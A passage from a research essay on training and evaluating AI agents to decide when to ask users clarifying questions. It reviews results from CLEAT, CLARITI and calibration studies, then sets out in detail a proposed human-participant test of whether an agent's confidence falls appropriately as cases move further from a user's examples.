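2. From that point, they run several continuations in which the agent asks a particular question, and several in which it proceeds as it normally would. It may still ask something of its own accord.
3. The value of the question is the difference between the two average results.
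4. A small model called the *controller* learns to predict this value for new conversations, and the agent itself learns from the same results.
5. They repeat the process as the agent improves.

With Q for the expected result after asking question z at point h, and V for the expected result of proceeding, the value of the question is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

This resembles the value of information, but that calculation assumes the agent will make the best use of the answer. CLEAT measures what this particular agent does with it. If the agent tends to ignore answers, asking has little value until it learns to use them. If it learns to find the traveller's usual seat in her old bookings, asking about seats becomes less valuable. These changes matter in practice. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller early on, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings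 they checked.

They compared CLEAT with other methods on ten tests, all using Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. This table shows four of the tests. The first measures success at planning travel. The second is Telepathy, a task the researchers kept out of training. The third measures whether the agent asks when a request is incomplete and proceeds when it is complete. The last measures correct answers to questions with missing information.

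| Method | Travel | Telepathy | Deciding whether to ask | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.7% | 49.1% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Prompting (Reflexion) | 29.3% | 52.0% | 71.6% | 45.0% |
| Value of information, with a tuned threshold | 49.2% | 39.0% | 71.9% | 44.6% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 50.5% | 39.0% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Rewarding final results | 42.3% | 54.9% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
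| CLEAT | 63.7% | 57.7% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten tests and beat CollabLLM on the two benchmarks where Huang and colleagues compared them. The agent itself had also improved, since it scored 59.5% on travel without the controller, well above the best alternative.

Rewarding final results takes into account what happens after the first reply, so it removes the bias that Herlihy and colleagues described. Its row in the table shows that it helped a lot with travel but hardly changed how well the agent decided whether to ask. Crediting questions for later success is apparently not enough if the agent never finds out what would have happened without them.

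### Asking more and asking better

An assistant that asks more often will catch more gaps, but it may also bother users about things it already knows, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in iPrefBench's forced question phase. The number of questions alone doesn't show which were useful.

CLEAT's test of when agents choose to ask penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask, but its scores are hard to interpret alone. If 80% of the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked about every request would score 80% without any judgment. The score is therefore most useful alongside how often the agent asked about complete requests.

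Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what makes a good question in software engineering. They had GPT-5 remove information from each of 500 software problem reports in three different ways. On a sample of 700 of these shortened reports, an agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Details of the error, such as the message on the screen, scored highest at 0.18. Guidance on how to write the fix scored 0.10, and a description of what the software should do scored 0.06. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order may be wrong. But an error message plausibly helps most, because it can include the name of the file where the problem is.

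A question about the right subject is useless if the user can't answer it. She can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" by looking, but to answer "What internal error handling logic failed?" she would probably need to fix the bug herself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tended to be about visible behaviour rather than the software's internal state. Asking more questions often didn't help and sometimes made results worse, because the extra answers added irrelevant material.

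They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Training rewarded questions about information that matters and that users can supply, and discouraged repetition. With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved about as many problems as with GPT-5's (36.8%), but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. However, every report in the test had something missing, so the result is little evidence of whether CLARITI would ask nothing when a report was complete.

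Huang and colleagues found that informative questions can also lower an agent's scores. When they chose which questions to practise by how much the answers would reveal about the user, rather than by how much the questions improved the result, scores were 3.3 points lower on airline tasks and 2.0 points lower on telecom tasks than with no guidance. This may be because conversations had a limited number of turns, and the questions used up turns that the agent needed for the work.

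### What the training leaves out

CLEAT's controller asks a question whenever it predicts that asking will improve the result at all. This rule is correct if the result already accounts for the user's time, but the result reflects only what the benchmark's designers thought to include. If they left out interruptions, the agent will learn to interrupt the user for a negligible gain. A developer who wants an agent to account for the traveller's $2 has to include it in the reward.

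Training also needs to include complete requests, so that the agent can practise *not* asking. C3PO used similar-looking requests for much the same purpose, to teach a model where feedback didn't apply.

The simulated users are another weakness. CLEAT has to replay the same conversation several times with the same hidden goal, which is impossible with a real person because she would remember her earlier answers. Simulated users also tend to know exactly what they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, but a real user might have forgotten it, or know something useful that she never wrote down. Even the real people in the image study had a reference picture to match, so their experience may not apply to someone still deciding what she wants.

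Some methods also transfer badly to new tasks. Imitating demonstrations nearly doubled the untrained model's score on travel, but on Telepathy it scored about ten points below the untrained model. The value-of-information method with a tuned threshold did equally badly on Telepathy, and CLAM, which asks when a request seems ambiguous enough, scored 20.3%, less than half the untrained score. A habit or threshold that suits travel requests can evidently be wrong for another task. CLEAT improved the score on Telepathy, though by far less than on travel.

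### When a prompt is enough

Developers can sometimes get similar gains without any training. Huang and colleagues tested four prompting methods, including ReAct, which has the model alternate written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which has it review its own attempts. On average, all four beat training that rewards final results, by about three to six points at deciding whether to ask and about two to five points at answering questions with missing information. Each average comes from only three runs, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

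Herlihy and colleagues tested two ways of prompting a chatbot in 2024. One told the chatbot to ask about missing information when appropriate. The other learned from past conversations which of several prompts to use at each turn. In tests with simulated users, both gave better recommendations than the ordinary chatbot when requests were incomplete, and about as good when nothing was missing.

Prompts helped much less with travel planning. Reflexion raised the score by less than three points, while rewarding final results raised it by more than 15 and CLEAT raised it by 37. A prompt may be enough when the model could notice the gap by checking for it. It can help less when an agent has to choose several questions in a row and then use the answers to plan a trip.

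## How could calibrated extrapolation be tested?

Developers need a way to check that an agent extrapolates about as far as its evidence supports, whether they rely on training or on prompts. Most existing benchmarks score only what the agent did. *iPrefBench* scores whether the agent asked for details it couldn't infer, and the matched pairs that Lu and colleagues wrote score whether it applied a preference in the right one of two situations. Neither measures the agent's confidence, so neither shows whether that confidence falls as cases become less similar to the examples.

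Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing check in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They gave language models between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier likes and dislikes of comments on a Luxembourg news site, and had the models predict the next one. A small model, Ministral 3 8B, was right 54% of the time, while predicting from the reader's share of likes so far was right 59% of the time. The model was 75% confident on average when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely helped to tell right predictions from wrong ones. After training on other readers' reactions, it was right 76% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to less than one. But the study didn't separate comments similar to those the reader had already reacted to from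 unfamiliar ones, and Schwager and colleagues call for tests on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The test proposed below would make that separation. Nobody has run it, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

Several parts of the proposed test come from earlier work. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), about 40 people per setting answered questions about their taste in news for five minutes, then chose between two articles 15 times. The proposed test also has real people supply both the evidence and the right answers. Lin and colleagues let the assistant in their flight game either pick a flight or request another description, and the agent here has a similar choice. The penalties for mistakes and questions follow Horvitz's ask-or-act rule. The new part is that researchers vary the distance between the examples and the test case, and compare the agent's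 confidence with how often the preference carries over.

### Collecting the examples and the choices

1. Researchers pick several kinds of decision, such as plane seats, lunches and the style of emails. For each kind they write a set of example situations and a larger set of test situations. Every situation offers two options.
2. Raters who take no other part in the study judge how closely each test situation resembles the example situations. The researchers sort the test situations into near, middle and far, drop any that the raters disagree about, and publish the list before the first participant starts. If the examples are work trips, another work trip would probably be near, a holiday flight in the middle, and a theatre seat far.
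3. Each participant gives one, three or five examples of what she wants.
4. A week later, she makes her own choices in near, middle and far cases, in random order. Some of these choices should have real consequences. For instance, the researchers could buy her one of the lunches she picks.
5. The agent sees her examples and one test case, and nothing else about her. It states the probability that she will choose the option that fits her examples.
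6. The agent then picks an option or asks her. Its instructions give the costs, which are 10 for a wrong choice and 2 for a question. If it asks, it receives the choice she made.

Fixing the distances beforehand prevents researchers from labelling a case "far" because agents got it wrong. Participants should also decide their own cases, because outsiders' judgments are a poor substitute for theirs. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that people who judge which of two responses is better agree only about 65% of the time, partly because each imagines a different user or purpose.

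Each case has two options. If they are otherwise equally attractive, a participant whose examples have no bearing on the case would choose the fitting option about half the time. A rate of 0.5 in far cases would therefore suggest that the preference doesn't extend to those cases.

### Observed, taught or corrected

Researchers should also vary how the examples arise, using two groups. Participants in an observed group make choices in situations the researchers give them, such as three work trips, and don't know an agent will learn from their choices. Participants in a teaching group see a mixture of work trips and holidays, and pick the examples that would best show an assistant what they want.

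Some teachers will include a holiday trip among their examples, which makes a holiday flight a near case for them. The test should therefore compare teachers who showed only work trips with observed participants who were given only work trips to choose seats for. The agent sees the same kind of examples from both groups and is told truthfully whether they were taught or observed. If people teach as the theory predicts, fewer of these teachers than observed participants will want the aisle on holiday, and the agent should be less confident that a teacher will. With the numbers used earlier for the traveller, the agent's probability that the person wants the aisle should be 0.55 for a teacher and 0.875 for an observed participant.

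Researchers can test an agent on the same participant several times without it remembering earlier tests, so they need to recruit far fewer people. If they observed a participant make five choices, they can show the agent the first one, the first three or all five. This doesn't work when participants act as teachers and pick examples for the agent, because someone who may show only one example will pick it differently from someone who may show five. Each teacher therefore needs to know in advance how many examples she may show.

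A third group corrects something an agent has done, for example by changing a seat or deleting a line from an email. Each participant also writes a short note about when the correction applies, such as "only when I have a meeting to get to". The agent receives every correction in two runs, once with the note and once without it. Both runs are scored against the same later choices by the participant, so any difference in the agent's scores comes from the note.

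### Scoring an agent

*Calibration at each distance* compares the agent's average stated probability with the share of cases in which participants chose the fitting option.

The *Brier score* is the squared error of a probability forecast. If the agent states probability q, and y is 1 when the participant chooses the fitting option and 0 when she doesn't, its score for that case is (q − y)². Lower is better. If the true rate is p, the average score is

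p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the *excess* that comes from stating the wrong probability. The second part remains even for someone who knows the exact rate but nothing else, because people at the same distance make different choices. Saying 0.5 every time always scores 0.25. Ministral scored 0.29 on the news comments before training and 0.16 afterwards. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because the score also improves when a model gets better at telling cases apart. Researchers should therefore report calibration separately.

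The *over-extension rate* is how often, when the preference doesn't hold, the agent applies it without asking. The *under-extension rate* is how often, when the preference does hold, the agent picks the other option without asking. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) similarly labels each preference as one to apply or suppress in a given context.

*Regret* is the agent's average loss minus that of the best policy. The best policy here uses how often preferences carry over at each distance but no other information about the individual participant.

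Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence at all three distances, but its predictions are correct at rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. It is confident enough to act at every distance, so it never asks the user.

| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Stated probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Excess Brier score | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average cost of acting | 1 | 3 | 5 |
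| Cost of asking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The agent is right to act in near cases and should ask in the others. It applies the preference to everyone who doesn't share it, so its over-extension rate is 100% at every distance. That same rate affects one participant in ten in near cases and one in two in far cases, so the rates need to be reported alongside the losses from the agent's choices.

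Confidence this flat is plausible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their recommendations across several catalogues of products and businesses. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, and it depended more on the model than on the catalogue. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident therefore depended mostly on how hard the catalogue was.

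An agent can also be perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Suppose that in far cases, half the participants choose the fitting option 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An agent that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, scores 0.25 and always asks, for a penalty of 2. An agent that can tell the two halves apart from their examples predicts 0.9 or 0.1. It is also calibrated, but it scores 0.09 and its average penalty is 1. Its regret is −1, which means it learned something from the examples that it couldn't have learned from distance alone.

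### Baselines and costs

Tsvilodub and colleagues used an exact Bayesian assistant as a benchmark. Such an assistant requires a known list of possible preferences. No such list exists for real people, so the proposed test needs cruder comparisons.

Three baselines ignore the details of the case: always apply the preference, never apply it, and always ask. A fourth is the population average, which comes from a separate group of participants who make the test choices without giving any examples first. An agent that can't beat this average has learned nothing useful from the examples. The last baseline is a person who sees the same examples, states a probability and faces the same penalties. People may also do poorly at this, which would matter when interpreting an agent's low score.

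The agent's instructions should state the costs, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that tests that count only correct answers lead models to guess, and that a model can't sensibly decide whether to guess unless it is told the penalty. The costs match the traveller's $10 seat and $2 question, so the agent should again act when it is more than 80% sure.

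A test with a single set of penalties would be easy to game, so this table varies the penalty for an error and keeps the penalty for a question at 2. It shows the total regret over one near, one middle and one far case, with the same true rates as before.

| Policy | Error costs 4 | Error costs 10 | Error costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always apply | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Never apply | 4.8 | 16 | 78 |
| Always ask | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
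| Say 0.9 every time and follow the rule | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Say 0.6 every time and follow the rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the penalty for an error were always 10, a developer could get a regret of only 1 by training an agent to ask about everything. The same agent would do badly if the penalty were 4, because most of its questions would add more penalty than they prevent. So researchers should vary the penalties from case to case and report how often an agent asks in near cases, where questions are least useful.

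The last row represents an agent that ignores the examples and states a population average of 0.6. It does better than the overconfident agent that reads them. However, three cost levels test only three thresholds, so two agents whose stated probabilities fall on the same side of each threshold get the same regret. The Brier score is more sensitive because, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, scores of this kind amount to a mixture of tests at many thresholds. The agent that always says 0.6 has a total excess of 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the one that always says 0.9.

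### How many participants?

The main practical question is how many people it takes to tell a rate of 0.7 from a rate of 0.9. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed in each of two groups is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.9 and 0.7, this comes to about 62 people in each group. Checking a stated probability of 0.9 against a true rate of 0.7 takes only about 24 people, because the stated probability has no sampling error.

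Five groups give evidence: one observed group, three teaching groups (for one, three and five examples) and one group that makes corrections. Together they need 310 people with usable examples. Some people's examples won't be usable, because some teachers will include a holiday and some observed participants will choose the aisle once and the window twice. If half of the participants give usable examples, the researchers need 620. The population-average group adds 62, and if a fifth of all participants don't return for the second session, the total is about 850. The researchers must decide whose examples are usable before they look at anyone's later choices.

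This study is fairly large, but once it exists, it can be used to test any number of agents. It would still be too small to detect subtle miscalibration. With 62 people, the margin of error around a rate of 0.7 is about 11 percentage points, and distinguishing a rate of 0.8 from 0.9 would take about 200 people per group. Recruiting more participants helps more than having each one make more choices, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

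### Does stated confidence guide what models do?

The test uses the agent's stated probability to measure how far it extrapolates. That would be misleading if the probability had little to do with the agent's actions, and recent research on factual questions suggests that this is a real problem.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points, from 0.1 to 100, they would lose for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned one point and declining earned none, so at the highest penalty a model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

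The models' stated confidence was still useful when someone else acted on it. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 on a scale where declining every question scores 0. When the researchers ignored its decisions about whether to answer and applied the rule to its stated confidence, the score rose to −0.09. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

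Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a stronger connection between confidence and behavior. They measured four models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. In Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most.

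A model's confidence can affect whether it answers, but the model may not follow the threshold it is given. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it abstained more as that level rose, but it was much too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained half the time even when it was 80% confident.

Moon's results show how easily an evaluator could misread such behaviour. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with thresholds stated in the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, reduced it by less than one percentage point. In the proposed test, an agent might ask more questions because its instructions mention questions, without weighing the downsides of asking.

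Moon also used a consistency check. A model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. With the plain wording, models failed this check on up to 40% of their questions. The check would also apply to the proposed test, where an agent that asks about a seat when the penalty for an error is 10 should never book it without asking when the penalty is 40.

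An agent's stated probability may also partly reflect its readiness to act, such as by booking a seat, and not just how likely it is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to a user. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Probabilities calculated from a model's output predicted correctness better than the ratings did, but many commercial models don't reveal them.

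Researchers should score three things separately: the agent's stated probability, what it did, and what it would have done if it had followed that probability. Suppose an agent correctly puts the probability that the user wants an aisle seat on a holiday flight at 0.7, but books the aisle without asking. Its probability has no excess error, and following it would have meant asking, with no regret. Its actual regret is 1, so the fault is in its decision. An agent that says 0.9 and books the aisle has the same regret, but the fault is in its probability, so it needs a different remedy. Researchers should also run some cases without requesting a probability, in case stating one changes what the agent does.

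If acting on the agent's stated probabilities works better than letting it decide when to ask, a developer could have a simple program make that decision. But the program would need calibrated probabilities, and adjustments that work on one kind of case may fail on another. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On trivia like its training questions, it released 31% of answers instead of 20%, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it scored worse than releasing nothing. An adjustment fitted to cases close to the user's examples could likewise fail on more distant ones, so researchers should test it at distances it wasn't fitted to.

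### People who are still making up their minds

A participant may have no preference until someone presents her with a choice, as with the hiker who had never heard of lug depth, so giving examples could itself create one. After choosing the aisle three times, she may choose it again just to be consistent. If everyone who gave examples, including those who chose the window, ends up with stronger or different tastes than the group that gave none, the first session has changed what people want. The researchers would then need to say that they measured preferences after practice, which may differ from a new user's.

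People also change their minds between sessions. To measure this, the second session should repeat some of the original example situations. If each participant prefers one of two options and picks it 90% of the time, their choices on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the researchers see matches at about that rate, they shouldn't expect anyone to predict near cases with more than 90% accuracy. The scoring is still fair, because a calibrated agent would say 0.9 rather than 1. But the researchers need to distinguish these changes from limits on a preference's scope. If participants pick their preferred option 90% of the time for repeated work trips and 70% for holidays, that would suggest the change of situation accounts for the 20-point difference.

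### Why not simulate the participants?

Simulated users would be far cheaper than 850 people, but testing with them can overstate how well an agent performs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people doing the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of the necessary information at the start, and showed less real uncertainty. They also tended to work around an agent's mistakes without objecting. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people. On an index of how closely users resembled real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

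Better measures of realism may not solve this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed how the agents ranked, but none of three existing sets of checks detected the alteration. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated users in a widely used benchmark can't decide that they no longer want what they came for. Similarly, whoever wrote a simulated traveller for the proposed test would have decided in advance how far her love of aisle seats extends, so the test would measure whether the agent agrees with the writer.

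Using recorded choices avoids that problem, but unlike real answers, the recorded ones always arrive immediately and are always right. If one answer in ten were wrong, the average penalty for asking would rise from 2 to 3, and asking and acting would be equally good in the middle cases. The agent also can't choose its own wording, so the test measures whether it knows when to ask, not how well it asks. A smaller study in which participants answer the agent's own questions live could check how much this matters.

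Agents may also do better at choosing between two options than at open-ended work, as Lu and colleagues found. A good score on the proposed test would therefore be only a first step towards trusting an agent to write emails or plan trips.

### Results that would count against the test

The design assumes that participants' preferences carry over to far cases less often than to near ones. If they carried over equally often, the raters' judgments of distance would be measuring something irrelevant to preferences. The researchers could then try different raters or situations, but they shouldn't rearrange the existing cases until the expected pattern appears.

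The examples might also contain too little information. If neither the agents nor the people who saw the examples could predict choices better than the population average, the test would mostly measure knowledge of people in general. That result would be an interesting finding about people, but it would make the test useless for comparing how well agents learn from a user. This could easily happen with a single example. Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful profile of a user from 16 to 32 choices, but the proposed test uses at most five.

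If teachers and observed participants who gave the same examples later made the same choices, an agent would have no reason to treat the two groups differently, and the test should stop rewarding agents for doing so. If an agent did well with seats but badly with lunches and emails, a single overall score would be misleading, and developers would have to test each kind of decision separately.

Researchers could check the test against ordinary use by giving several agents to real users for a month and counting the corrections, the unnecessary questions and the mistakes that nobody caught in time. The most damaging result would be that the agents with the lowest regret on the test didn't save their users any trouble, because developers would then have no reason to use the test.
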